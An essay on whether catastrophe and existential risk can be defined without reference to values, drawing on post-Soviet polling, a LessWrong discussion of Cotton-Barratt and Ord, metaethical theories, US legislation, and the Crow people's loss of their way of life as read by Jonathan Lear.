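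Eastern Germans were once nearly as fond of the communist past as Russians, but they did not regret its end. In 2009 *Der Spiegel* reported an Emnid survey in which 49% of eastern Germans said that East Germany had had more good sides than bad, and another 8% said that life there had been happier and better than in reunified Germany. Yet when Pew surveyed eastern Germans in 2019, about nine in ten said that unification had been good for Germany. Opinion may have changed in the ten years between the surveys, but the answers are compatible anyway, since people can miss their old jobs, neighbours and youth and still be glad that the Wall came down. Neither question measured the lasting harm that Stasi surveillance did, which people may not have noticed in themselves.

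### Disagreements about facts, victims and comparisons

Someone who says that the Soviet state was the disaster and someone who says that its collapse was may disagree about:

- the facts
- whose losses to count
- what to compare the event with
- how good or bad the outcomes were

Only the last is strictly a disagreement about values. It remains when two people agree on what happened, count the same people's losses and have the same alternative in mind.

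Russians' beliefs about the facts of Soviet rule have changed. In 2000, Levada asked people to pick from a list what was characteristic of the country's path under Soviet rule, and 37% chose the state's care for ordinary people. By 2019, Pipiya reports, this had risen to 59%, while the share who chose persecution of dissidents and KGB control over everyone had fallen from 20% to 13%. By then fewer people remembered the Soviet period as adults, and politicians had learned to use it. The Kennan Institute describes how the Communist Party presents it as a time of prosperity and the ruling party as a time of national greatness. When Levada asked in 2020 what came to mind first at the words "Soviet era", 16% mentioned stability and order, and 1% mentioned repression, the camps or famine. It is hard to tell how many of the others didn't know the history and how many thought first of something else.

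Disagreement about whose losses to count is clearest between age groups. The table gives Pipiya's results from a February 2020 Levada survey of 1,614 people. The last column shows how many agreed, definitely or on the whole, that the Soviet era was the best time in the country's history, with high welfare and opportunities for ordinary citizens.

| Age | Regret the collapse | Agree it was the "best time" |
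|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 33% | 63% |
| 25–39 | 49% | 71% |
| 40–54 | 71% | 75% |
| 55 and over | 82% | 82% |

At least three in ten of the youngest group agreed that the Soviet era was the country's best time but did not say they regretted its end. The most likely explanation is that they lost nothing when it ended. The older groups had lost savings, jobs and sometimes relatives. In an earlier Levada poll, 85% of pensioners and 79% of people on low incomes regretted the collapse, compared with 60% overall, according to Interfax's *Most Russians regret the fall of the Soviet Union*.

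In Profil's *Europe's Last Geopolitician?* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kuchins wrote that Putin's statement about the Soviet collapse is hard to disagree with if we take it as a Russian citizen speaking to Russians. This makes the verdict relative to those affected, but it leaves out the Estonians and Lithuanians, whom the collapse also affected, and the roughly one quarter of Russians who tell pollsters they don't regret it.

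These surveys, like any polls taken decades after a disaster, record only the judgements of survivors, who have usually lost less than those who died. They can't include the views of the people the Soviet state shot in 1937, many of whom left no children to speak for them, or of the men who died in 1994, after the state collapsed.

Armenia shows how much people's views of the Soviet break-up depend on what they compare it with. In a 2019 survey by CRRC, a research organisation in the Caucasus, 45% of Armenians called the dissolution a good thing for Armenia and 40% a bad one. In CRRC's *Caucasus Barometer 2021 Armenia*, conducted in the winter of 2021–22, 23% said good and 67% bad. Between the two surveys, Armenia had lost a war with Azerbaijan, with which it had once shared a Soviet government and army. In neighbouring Georgia, which had fought no new war, the share who said "bad" fell slightly,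 from 43% to 38%. Armenians are unlikely to have changed their basic values so much in under three years. More probably, they were comparing the Soviet Union with a present that had become much worse. Slobodov (2022) also found that people's views of the dissolution were associated with their life satisfaction in both countries.

In the early 1990s, the Baltic economies shrank by a third or more and men's life expectancy fell sharply, much as in Russia. But Balts could compare Soviet rule with the independence they had before 1940, and later with membership of the European Union. Many Russians compare the 1990s with the relatively secure 1970s. Few people in either group seem to compare the collapse with a violent break-up like Yugoslavia's, although almost everyone was lucky by that standard.

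### How much is left for values

Levada asks people who regret the collapse to choose their reasons from a card. In 2018, 52% of them chose the destruction of the unified economy, and 36% chose no longer feeling part of a great power. The second reason seems to reflect a difference in values. The Soviet Union was a superpower, and an Estonian can agree that Russians lost that status without thinking the loss was bad. People who gave this reason made up about 24% of all Russian adults in 2018 (36% of the 66% who regretted the collapse) and about 29% in 2021, when 46% of those with regrets chose it.

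These answers are only a rough guide to how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed about the facts, the victims and the comparison. Respondents could choose several reasons, and some who missed living in a superpower might not have regretted the Soviet Union's end if they had kept their savings. Others might have chosen the economy because they value equality more than freedom.

Another Levada question comes closer to isolating values, because it takes both the deaths and the achievements of the Stalin era for granted and leaves people to weigh them. In 2019 Levada asked whether the era's great goals and results justified the human sacrifices of the Soviet people. Almost half said that the sacrifices were justified at least to some extent, and about as many said that nothing could justify them. Levada Center's *Отношение к фигуре Сталина в июле 2026 года* (2026) reports that in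 July 2026 more than half of Russians still viewed Stalin positively and about a tenth viewed him negatively.

Even here, people may have had different facts in mind. Someone might answer "justified" because they think that Stalin's government killed tens of thousands and that the country would otherwise have lost the war with Germany. They could share the values of someone who knows about the 680,000 executions and doubts that they helped win the war. To separate differences in values from differences in factual beliefs, a pollster would have to give respondents the same figures and the same account of what would otherwise have happened, and none of these surveys did. The surveys show that much of the disagreement is not about values. They also suggest that a substantial part is, perhaps involving a quarter of Russians or more, but they can't establish how large that part is.

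They also leave out an important difference in values. Someone who only counts deaths will compare the 2.5 to 3 million early deaths after 1991 with those from the executions and the famine, and may conclude that the two disasters were roughly similar in size. Someone who thinks it is much worse for a state to shoot people than to fail to keep them alive will reject the comparison, even if every number is right.

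### Whether collapse usually helps ordinary people

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, gives a more general reason to doubt that the end of a state is a disaster. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he calls states that rest on hierarchy and force "Goliaths". As The Tyee (2025) summarises his view, the periods after their fall that historians have called dark ages were dark mainly for kings, priests and warriors, while ordinary people often lived better. They no longer had to pay taxes to a palace or fight its wars.

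One of Kemp's modern examples is Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in January 1991, eleven months before the Soviet Union did. According to the Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse*, he holds that Somalia was better off without the dictatorship, even with warlords fighting over the country. The economist Peter Leeson's *Better Off Stateless* (2007) offers some support for this. It compared the last years of the dictatorship with 2000 to 2005 and found that most measures of welfare had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality.

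But this comparison skips the early 1990s, when war and famine probably killed more than 200,000 Somalis. Those who lived to 2005 may well have been better off than under the dictator, but the people who starved in 1992 were not. The same difficulty affects Kemp's ancient cases, where the evidence is much thinner. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes, as Kemp does, that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Archaeologists can show from skeletons that later people were taller or better fed, but they have much more difficulty showing how many died before conditions improved.

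The Soviet Union is also an awkward test of Kemp's claim, because much of its structure survived. Kemp defines societal collapse as the sudden loss of hierarchical government, energy and dense cities, but Russians in 1992 still had ministries, power stations and cities such as Moscow. They also relied on the state for wages, pensions and heating, as a Bronze Age farmer did not, so even a partial failure of government could hurt them badly. Male life expectancy in Russia was more than four years higher in 2019 than in 1990, but comparing only those two years misses the millions of early deaths in between.

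## A religion proved false: can a definition of catastrophe depend on what people value?

A Russian and an Estonian could agree on every fact about the end of the Soviet Union and still disagree about whether it was a disaster, because some Russians value having belonged to a superpower. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe by the expected value lost, so the two would reach different answers under that definition if each judged value by what he or she cares about.

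Readers of the online forum LessWrong argued about this question in 2015 while discussing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report. One critic complained that the report's definition of existential catastrophe shifts the whole difficulty onto the word "value", which is "opaque, slippery" and can be read in wildly different ways. The critic wrote that if someone proved beyond doubt that the story of Jesus was a hoax, this would count as an existential catastrophe for Christians.

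One commenter accepted this and saw no problem with it, because people who value different things can still discuss expected value without confusion as long as they tell each other accurately what they value. The commenter added that a non-Christian might even try to keep the proof from Christians, if they would lose much more than anyone would gain from their learning the truth. Asked whether the proof would then be an existential catastrophe, the commenter answered, "It's not one for me, but it might be for somebody else." Another commenter objected that extinction is a fact whatever anyone believes, whereas expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder".

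Part of this disagreement comes from confusing what harms Christians with what Christians judge to be a catastrophe. The non-Christian who hides the proof is thinking of harm, and she weighs the believers' grief by her own values. "It's not one for me" is more naturally read as a remark about judgement. Only judgements can depend on the observer in the way the objection requires, since a drought ruins a farmer whatever observers think of it.

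A commenter who wrote as one of the report's authors said that value was "deliberately subjective". The authors' side held that the moral framework affects what counts as an existential catastrophe, but that the definition isn't tied to any particular framework. Someone replied that anyone who thinks all frameworks agree about some catastrophes should show that they do. Even a new world war might look good to people who expect it to bring the Rapture, when God takes believers up to heaven.

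### Bad news and real losses

Another reply to the critic was that the proof would not destroy value, because Christians would only learn that they had overestimated how much there was. Someone then pointed out that if expected value reflects what we know, discovering a comet on course for Earth would itself be a catastrophe, and we could avoid that catastrophe by not looking. The commenter writing as an author said that the report specified objective probabilities to prevent this. When asked where such probabilities come from, the commenter suggested something like an average of the opinions of many hypothetical observers. The questioner could not see how that would produce anything objective. The commenter then proposed setting the word "objective" aside and imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

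The proof resembles the discovery in Greaves's Secret lock-in, which would inform people of a disaster without causing it. Whether we count what the proof reveals or only what it causes can greatly change the size of the loss. Suppose a believer is 90% sure that there is a heaven, and values her existence at 1,000 if there is one and at 10 if there isn't. Its expected value is then 901. The proof removes her hope of heaven and the comfort of her faith, which was worth 2, leaving her with 8. By her own estimates, she has lost more than 99% of what she had. An observer who already knew that there was no heaven would have put the value at 10 before the proof and 8 after, a loss of a fifth.

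St Paul makes a similar distinction in his first letter to the Corinthians. If Christ did not rise from the dead, he writes, Christians who have died are lost, and those whose hope in Christ is for this life only are the most pitiable of people. They would be pitiable even if nobody ever discovered that Christ had not risen.

The same thing can happen to someone who has lived in a police state. Imagine a man who opens his Stasi file in 1992 and finds that his closest friend had been informing on him since the week they met. Because of the discovery, he loses the evenings they would have spent together and his pleasure in remembering the earlier ones. Those losses are real, but he doesn't lose a loyal friend, because he never had one. The Stasi did the rest of the damage years before he read the file.

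A proof that a religion was false could do more harm than my example allows, since congregations might break up and a shared way of life might end. But the critic's objection needs an event that destroys something believers value, rather than one that shows it was never there. A possible example is Albania, where the communist government closed every church and mosque in 1967 under a ban that lasted until 1990. A Christian who believes that nobody can reach heaven without baptism may conclude that Albanians who died unbaptised in those years suffered an endless loss. An atheist sees 23 years of persecution that was terrible for those who lived through it but eventually stopped.

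Much of this disagreement is about facts rather than values, though no historian can settle it. If the atheist became convinced that heaven exists and that baptism is the only way in, he would probably agree with her. A clearer clash of values involves a man who wants to hear Mass sung in his village for its own sake, whether or not God exists. He and a neighbour who finds the singing tedious may share every belief about this world and the next and still disagree about how much the village lost.

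### What people say and what they do

Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that one can learn what Christians value by asking them. People may misreport their values, or believe they hold values they don't. One commenter described a college roommate who went through a phase of wanting to reach heaven as soon as possible but thought suicide a mortal sin. He took walks at night in dark clothes along a badly lit road and said he hoped a car would hit him. Since most Christians don't do this, the commenter inferred that their values are much closer to a humanist's than their words suggest, and that they say these things mainly to show support for their side.

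This inference is too quick because, as another commenter pointed out, Catholics consider such risk-taking sinful in itself, so a believer who wants heaven has good reason to stay on the pavement. She may also have work to do on earth. In his letter to the Philippians, Paul says that he longs to depart and be with Christ but that the Philippians need him to stay alive. Even the roommate's behaviour is hard to interpret, since he may have been trying to impress the leader of the college Christian club.

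People's values are even harder to infer from their behaviour when they are afraid. In East Germany's 1986 parliamentary election, the official count gave the only permitted list 99.94% of the vote. In the free election of March 1990, the ruling party, under a new name, won about 16%. Some voters had surely changed their minds in four years, but most of the difference must have come from having a choice. The reply that differing values cause no confusion "as long as everyone correctly communicates" them therefore depends on communication that a police state works hard to prevent.

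### What "The police state was a catastrophe" means

Suppose a former prisoner and a retired secret policeman agree about how many people their police state jailed, what it built and what would have happened without it. She says it was a catastrophe and he says it wasn't. Philosophers in metaethics, the study of the meaning and truth of moral claims, explain their dispute in several ways.

On a realist account, such as the one David Enoch defends in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), the truth of her sentence doesn't depend on her attitude or his. If she is right, he has made a mistake, just as he would have if he had miscounted the prisons. We can't tell from realism alone which of them is right. The subjects' values could also matter under realism, because the correct moral theory might be that people are harmed when their deepest aims fail. A realist faces the awkward question of how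 the two of them could find out the answer when they already agree on everything an investigator could check.

According to speaker-relative contextualism, "catastrophe" works a little like "local". A restaurant that someone in Leipzig calls local isn't local for a speaker in Lisbon. Similarly, when the prisoner says the police state was a catastrophe, she means roughly that it was one by the standards she accepts. James Dreier's *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990) defends a similar view about moral words. This view makes both the prisoner and the policeman right, which seems to leave them with nothing to argue about. The policeman could tell her, "What you say is perfectly true, and it was no catastrophe," and she would not feel that he had conceded anything. Contextualists can reply that the two are arguing over which standards to use, for instance in the country's schoolbooks.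 That is a real dispute, even if neither has said anything false.

Relativists about truth want to preserve the idea that the prisoner and the policeman contradict each other. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane develops the idea that one person can deny exactly what another claims, even though the claim's truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. The prisoner's claim is true and the policeman's denial is false by her standards, and the reverse holds by his.

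MacFarlane's approach and contextualism give different results when somebody changes his mind. Suppose a loyal schoolteacher says in 1975 that the regime is no catastrophe. By 1995 he has learned nothing new about it but cares more about freedom. If contextualism is correct, what he said in 1975 was true by the standards he held then, and he has nothing to take back. On MacFarlane's approach, he must judge the old claim by his present standards and withdraw it. This is closer to how people talk, since the teacher is more likely to say "I was wrong" than to say that his claim was true when he made it. Many philosophers nevertheless find it hard to see what it would mean for one claim to be true as assessed by one person and false as assessed by another.

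Expressivists deny that "The police state was a catastrophe" is mainly a description. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that moral statements express feelings, and later expressivists speak more broadly of attitudes or plans. On this view, when the prisoner condemns the regime and the policeman refuses to, they disagree as two people do when one wants to tear down an old prison and the other wants to keep it. Peter Geach raised a lasting difficulty for this view in *Assertion* (1965). Someone who says "If the police state was a catastrophe, its leaders owe the victims compensation" hasn't condemned anything, yet "catastrophe" seems to keep its usual meaning. Philosophers still argue about whether expressivists' solutions work.

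An expressivist need not think the regime was bad only because people disliked it. Simon Blackburn, a prominent expressivist, treats "It would have been fine if we had all approved" as another moral claim, and a bad one. The prisoner can reject it by condemning the regime even in the imagined case where she has learned to love it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's phrase "whatever it is we care about" sounds contextualist, because "we" refers to different people when different people say it. But a realist can put the correct values into the definition, and an expressivist can put in the values she is prepared to act on. The definition makes catastrophe a matter of opinion only if we add the separate and much more controversial claim that no set of values is better than any other.

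### Whose approval counts

People sometimes argue that the police state wasn't a catastrophe, because whether it was one is relative to values and most of its subjects valued it. The conclusion doesn't follow without the further assumption that the subjects' values are the ones to judge by, which is a moral claim that somebody has to defend.

The prisoner doesn't have to accept it, even if she is a relativist. Her standards may include a rule that no state may jail people for telling jokes. By those standards the regime did something terrible, and neither a minister's satisfaction nor a 95% approval rate changes that. Bernard Williams pointed out a related inconsistency in *Morality* (1972). Some relativists argue that it is wrong for one society to condemn another's values because "right" only means "right for a given society", but they are then using "wrong" in the non-relative sense they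 have ruled out.

She may think that a people's own judgment of its government deserves great weight. The subjects' approval then matters because she has decided that it should, and she can give it less weight where censors have helped to produce it. Even the victims' approval needn't settle the question. Polina Zhemchuzhina, whose husband Vyacheslav Molotov was Stalin's foreign minister, spent about four years in prison and exile and remained devoted to Stalin until she died. Someone who thinks that arbitrary arrest is wrong can still count her arrest among Stalin's crimes.

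German judges faced a practical version of this question after reunification. In 1984 two border guards had shot dead a twenty-year-old man as he tried to climb the Berlin Wall. The guards argued that East German law allowed it. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld their convictions, ruling that a law which permitted such killings violated human rights too gravely to excuse the guards. The judges didn't need to agree about metaethics to reach this ruling, because a realist and an expressivist can both refuse to judge the Wall by the standards of the people who ran it.

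### Leaving values out

A simpler response to this disagreement is to define catastrophe without mentioning value. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) give a political reason to do so. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the study of it to the values of a particular group.

They think that group has been small. The "Techno-Utopian Approach", as they call it, combines transhumanism, which sees value in exploring posthuman ways of life, with total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which often puts effects on the distant future first. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the respondents were men. They also point to a strange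 result of Bostrom's definition. If humanity lived sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress, the definition would put this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

That example damages at least the idea that everyone shares Bostrom's standard, but the surveys are less damaging. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular theory may be correct, and a person doesn't have to be a consequentialist, let alone a transhumanist, to think that a permanent world police state would be a catastrophe. Bostrom also stated his assumptions openly in 2013: people's lives usually have positive value, the value of separate lives adds up, and it makes no difference when a life takes place. He said that all of these could be relaxed.

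Cremer and Kemp see this openness as an advantage. They worry more about definitions that leave "value" or "potential" undefined, because writers may supply their own ideals without noticing. Ord, for instance, treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but people who care most about equality or freedom may not see why it must be one.

They also argue that Ord's plan for dealing with disagreement is circular. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. But we can't tell which risks threaten our potential until we have some idea of what it is. This hardly matters for an asteroid, since almost any idea of our potential requires survivors, but it matters a great deal for a police state whose ministers think permanent order is the best humanity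 could hope for.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject. Philosophers would study how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are good, while risk researchers would study how likely extinction and global catastrophes are. Researchers often define a global catastrophe by a death toll, such as a tenth of humanity, and people can estimate the chance of that even if they share no views about the good life.

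Philosophers would have to decide whether a police state that killed few people was a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp accept this, writing that we have to define what is morally valuable before we can identify a dystopia. They suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which seems sensible, and a cruel and permanent world police state would surely be among them. But choosing dystopias this way still depends on judgments about what is bad.

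### Moving the disagreement

Greaves examined purely descriptive definitions in 2023, after Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her in correspondence that such definitions might have some advantages. One possible advantage is that they avoid openly evaluative language, which some scientists discourage. Another is that they might help people with different values talk to each other.

Greaves doubts that a descriptive definition would help much. If the prisoner and the policeman agree to call an event a catastrophe when it kills a tenth of humanity, they will agree that their police state, which killed far fewer, wasn't one. But they will disagree about whether some things that aren't catastrophes are just as bad. If they instead call an event a catastrophe when it destroys most of what is valuable, they will agree that catastrophes are dreadful but disagree about which events are catastrophes.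 Greaves thinks neither definition is clearly better for discussion. A descriptive definition does make forecasting easier, since forecasters can tell in advance what would prove them right. But it makes deciding what to prevent harder if people assume they should try to prevent only catastrophes.

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant attributed to Daniel Dewey the idea that existential risk is a reduction in the number of options available to you. This is an attempt at a value-free definition, and it would cover police states because they take options away. But the participant thought that if we count options objectively, we end up counting arrangements of particles, which nobody cares about. Counting ordinary options is also a problem, because a government that bans one opposition party and introduces forty brands of toothpaste has increased the number of things its citizens can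 choose. To explain why this isn't a good trade, we have to say that some choices matter more than others.

People can disagree even about what counts as extinction. Participants in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord were divided on whether it would be extinction if everyone moved into computers, or if the Second Coming ended life on Earth and gave believers eternal life. They differed over what has to survive for us to count as having survived, not over biological facts.

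### The definitions in American law

Many people already used "existential risk" descriptively. According to IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the term more often refers to threats to the survival of the species, whereas Bostrom's definition also covers a lasting reduction in quality of life. The US Congress used the survival sense in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks.

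Imagine a global police state that kills ten thousand people while taking power. It keeps the hospitals open and the electricity on, and it never falls. The table applies three definitions from the U.S. Code to this case.

| Term | Definition | Does the police state qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | No, unless it makes extinction more likely |
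| Global catastrophic risk | The risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" | Only if permanent oppression harms civilisation or sets it back |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that may cause failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or "significant harm to human civilization" | Not on grounds of infrastructure; otherwise, again, only if oppression harms civilisation |

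Only the extinction test gives a result that the prisoner and the policeman would both accept, because it excludes everything the regime does to the living, even if the regime lasts a million years.

The other two tests depend on values, though they look factual. The policeman will point to the hospitals and say that civilisation has never run so smoothly. The prisoner will say that civilisation includes independent courts and the freedom to publish, and that the regime has set it back by centuries. They agree about what the regime has done but differ on what counts as progress, which anyone must decide before saying that something has been "set back".

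The examples in the Act don't resolve this. They are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Tyranny isn't among them, though a dictatorship that relied on new surveillance technology might qualify as an intentional threat from emerging technologies. An earlier draft wouldn't have resolved it either. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises a Senate bill that also covered events that would "destroy" human civilisation. Congress left "destroy" out of the final text, but it is hard to think of anything that would destroy civilisation without significantly harming it.

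Another definition in the Act covers disasters within a single area, including severe disruption to "national morale, or government functions". A violent coup might well qualify, but the police state that followed might not if it governed efficiently and morale was high among its loyal citizens.

The Department of Homeland Security published the first assessment under the Act in the autumn of 2024, according to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*. The assessment, prepared by Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), describes incidents that could set civilisation back "or even result in human extinction". The word "even" implies that extinction is the most severe outcome. Most people would agree, but Greaves notes that some ethical views do not treat early extinction as enormously bad, and that people who hold those views may still regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

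Congress could have covered police states in descriptive language. It might have included any government that rules more than half of humanity, jails people for peaceful criticism and has lasted fifty years. The prisoner and the policeman could both apply that test and get the same result. But legislators would have chosen jailing critics, rather than high taxes, because they thought it was worse. The policeman would understand the clause but question why a government he considers orderly was listed with asteroids. Greaves makes the general point that anyone who replaces evaluative words with descriptive ones relies on their own beliefs about values and facts to choose the replacements.

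## The Crow people: survival after the end of a way of life

A death toll would measure only part of what happened to the Crow, a people of the northern plains who call themselves the Apsáalooke. In the mid-nineteenth century they lived in and around the Yellowstone valley, in what are now Montana and Wyoming. They followed the buffalo and fought the Sioux, the Cheyenne and the Blackfeet over hunting grounds and horses. In 1876 they sided with the United States Army against the Sioux, hoping to keep their country, but within ten years they had lost their way of life.

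According to Krieg's *Chief Plenty Coups* (1966), the buffalo had nearly disappeared from the region by the time the railway arrived in 1882. The Crow then depended on food that the government handed out at its agency, so they could no longer move camp freely. A treaty had created their reservation in 1868, but The Point's *On Preservation* dates their confinement there to 1884. The government also outlawed war between tribes. Stealing a horse tethered in an enemy camp had been one of the most honoured things a Crow man could do, but the police now treated it as a crime.

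In 1851 the United States recognised about 38 million acres as Crow land. The reservation now covers about 2.3 million. In 1883, people who wanted to shrink it told a Senate subcommittee that it was too large for 3,500 Crow. The 1930 census counted fewer than 1,700. The tribe has since grown to more than 11,000 enrolled members, though enrolment and the old censuses count people somewhat differently. About 3,000 members spoke Crow in 2007.

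A demographer could reasonably call this a recovery. But the best-known Crow account of these years is that nothing happened in them.

### What Plenty Coups said

Plenty Coups (c. 1848–1932), the last chief of the Crow, told his story towards the end of his life to Frank Linderman, a white writer, who published it in 1930 as *American*. It is now in print as *Plenty-coups, chief of the Crows* (Linderman, 2002). Plenty Coups talked freely about his youth but would not talk about the years after the buffalo were gone. In a note at the back of the book, Linderman reports Plenty Coups's explanation that once the herds were gone, his people's hearts "fell to the ground" and nobody could raise them, and that "after this nothing happened."

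A great deal had happened in the ordinary sense. In 1883 Plenty Coups testified to the senators that he wanted houses, farms and cattle for his people. In January 1886 white thieves ran off his horses. According to a newspaper report that Krieg reprints, Plenty Coups tracked them into Wyoming, waited until they were busy skinning a stolen steer, and left with his own horses and theirs. He also led delegations to Washington to defend Crow land. Time's *Aborigine*, a review of Linderman's book, mentions that Plenty Coups urged young Crow men to enlist in the First World War, and that the government chose him to lay a wreath on behalf of American Indians at the tomb of the Unknown Soldier.

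### Lear's argument

The philosopher Jonathan Lear based his book *Radical Hope* (2006) on this remark. He asked what would have to be true of the Crow's situation if Plenty Coups had meant the remark literally. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview about the book, Lear stresses that he does not claim to know what Plenty Coups meant.

Lear starts with the practice of counting coups, from which the chief's English name comes. A coup was a recognised feat of bravery, such as striking an enemy in battle or taking his weapon while he was still alive. In one such feat, a warrior planted a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy and then had to hold that line or die. Lear thinks this mattered so much because the Crow were nomads. Their territory moved with them, so they needed a way to make rivals recognise its current edge.

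On the reservation a Crow could still push a stick into the ground, but doing so no longer marked a boundary that any enemy would contest. Lear explains this change by comparing it to ordering in a restaurant. If you order a buffalo burger and the waiter tells you that the last buffalo is dead, you have tried to order and failed. If restaurants no longer exist, you can't even try, because nothing you say would be an order. He thinks the Crow were in the second position. When an enemy drove a warrior back from his stick, the warrior had failed by standards that everyone understood, but on the reservation there was no longer any way to succeed or fail.

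This would have been less serious if war had been one career among several. Charles Taylor, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books (2007), compares the Crow with a champion footballer whose sport disappears. The footballer suffers a hard blow, but he can still be a good husband, earn money or join a political movement, because none of these depends on football. Among the Crow, war and hunting gave almost everything else its purpose. Parents named girls as well as boys after famous exploits, wives shared the honour of their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. Even a father's role was unclear without warrior's skills to hand on. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who raised children on the reservation, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

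Lear concludes that the Crow had lost the concepts by which a life could go well or badly. If an event matters only because it affects how someone's life is going, then after the buffalo left, a Crow life story had nothing to be about, and "nothing happened" is an accurate report.

Lear then considers how anyone could act well in that position. When Plenty Coups was about nine, he dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a bird known for listening to others and learning from them. The elders took this to mean that white people would take over the country and that the Crow might keep some of their land if they watched and learned. The dream didn't show what a good Crow life would be like afterwards. Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude "radical hope", a commitment to a future good that one doesn't yet have the concepts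 to describe. He argues that it took courage, in a broader sense than holding a line in battle, because Plenty Coups had to face what was coming and act without knowing what would count as success.

Taylor is not certain that such a hope can last without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. He also reports the objection that cooperating with the government was simply collaboration. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable. Lear declines to choose between Sitting Bull and Plenty Coups, but Taylor thinks the book shows that Plenty Coups was more realistic, since his delegations did keep large territories for the Crow. Taylor's point is fair about the land, but it doesn't show that the Crow survived because Plenty Coups cooperated, since the Sioux survived too.

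### Whether the concepts were really lost

Lear's reading relies heavily on four words. David Toole notes that Plenty Coups told his story through a translator, so the English may not match his phrasing closely. In the same note at the back of Linderman's book, Plenty Coups adds that there was little singing anywhere, and that Linderman knew this part of his life as well as he did, having seen what happened to the Crow. This sounds like a grieving man explaining why he would rather stop there. Lear sets aside the psychological reading because he wants to credit Plenty Coups with saying something true, but a grieving person can also say something true.

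The chief's conduct also counts against the idea that he had no concepts left to live by. After he recovered his horses in 1886, the newspaper reported that he was very proud of having taken the thieves' horses as well, so he was evidently still using some of the old standards.

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complains that Lear wavers between saying that the Crow way of life became impossible and saying that it became unintelligible, which are very different losses. Lear answers in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he is concerned with practical intelligibility, which people overlook when they think only about theoretical understanding. A historian can explain what it meant for a medieval knight to swear homage to his lord, but she can't decide to swear it herself. Plenty Coups likewise understood counting coups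 but could no longer plan to do it.

This answer makes the claim more believable but less drastic. A concept that people still understand can come back into use if circumstances change, and this one did. Joseph Medicine Crow, who grew up on the reservation, fought in Germany with the US Army in 1945. In *Counting Coup* (2006), he describes disarming a German soldier in hand-to-hand fighting, leading a war party and taking about fifty horses from a group of SS officers. When he came home, the elders decided that he had completed the deeds required of a war chief. If counting coups had made sense only in wars between tribes, as Lear writes, the elders could not have decided this. Lear could rightly reply that one man's luck in a foreign war did not restore a way of life. The better conclusion is that the Crow lost the life in which their central concepts had daily use, and for two generations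 had very little to apply them to, but kept the concepts.

Lear also writes that the loss of the Crow's concepts is not merely a loss from some point of view, because it is "the real loss of a point of view". He is right that an outsider who sees no merit in stealing horses can still recognise that the Crow lost something. But losing a point of view isn't always bad. A Spanish inquisitor brought back to life today could no longer try anyone for heresy or live by his idea of a well-spent life, and few people would call that a catastrophe. To say that the Crow suffered one, we have to add that outsiders forced the change on them, that it ruined nearly everyone's life at once, and that these things are bad.

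### Local, terminal and small

Bostrom classed the genocide of several Indian nations as terminal but only local. The Yahi of California were one people destroyed in this way. Their last known member, a man anthropologists called Ishi, died in 1916.

The Crow are harder to classify. Taylor says the issue in their case is not genocide, since many of them survived. But Bostrom's 2002 definition of "terminal" also covers survivors who can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. That fits Plenty Coups's generation, but not obviously a Crow engineer or teacher today, who may have no wish to live by hunting and raiding. By this definition, the same event was terminal for the Crow of 1884 but endurable for the Crow as a people, partly because their aspirations changed.

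Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, object to the classification itself. They think Bostrom defines existential risk so narrowly that it excludes the worst things people have done to each other. They are especially critical of his claim that even the worst past catastrophes, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They think this understates genocide, because those who commit it are trying to eliminate some ways of being human permanently. That seems to them to curtail humanity's potential permanently, and so to meet Bostrom's own definition.

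Bostrom can answer part of this. He puts genocide in the more severe of his two categories, and "local" describes how many people a genocide affects, not how much it matters to them. The perpetrators' intentions don't determine how much of humanity's potential a genocide destroys. After the Yahi died out, the rest of humanity could still do almost everything it could do before.

The remark about ripples is harder to defend, because it goes beyond classification. Bostrom supports it by saying that past catastrophes have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. In the early 1880s about one person in 400,000 was Crow, so if all of them had died, total human welfare would have hardly changed. Counting cultures instead of people would help only a little, since one language is a tiny fraction of the roughly 7,000 living today. Anyone who thinks that the destruction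 of the Crow would have been a catastrophe in the full sense has to treat the Crow, rather than humanity, as what was threatened. Bostrom's grid allows this, but his question about the fate of the species doesn't cover it.

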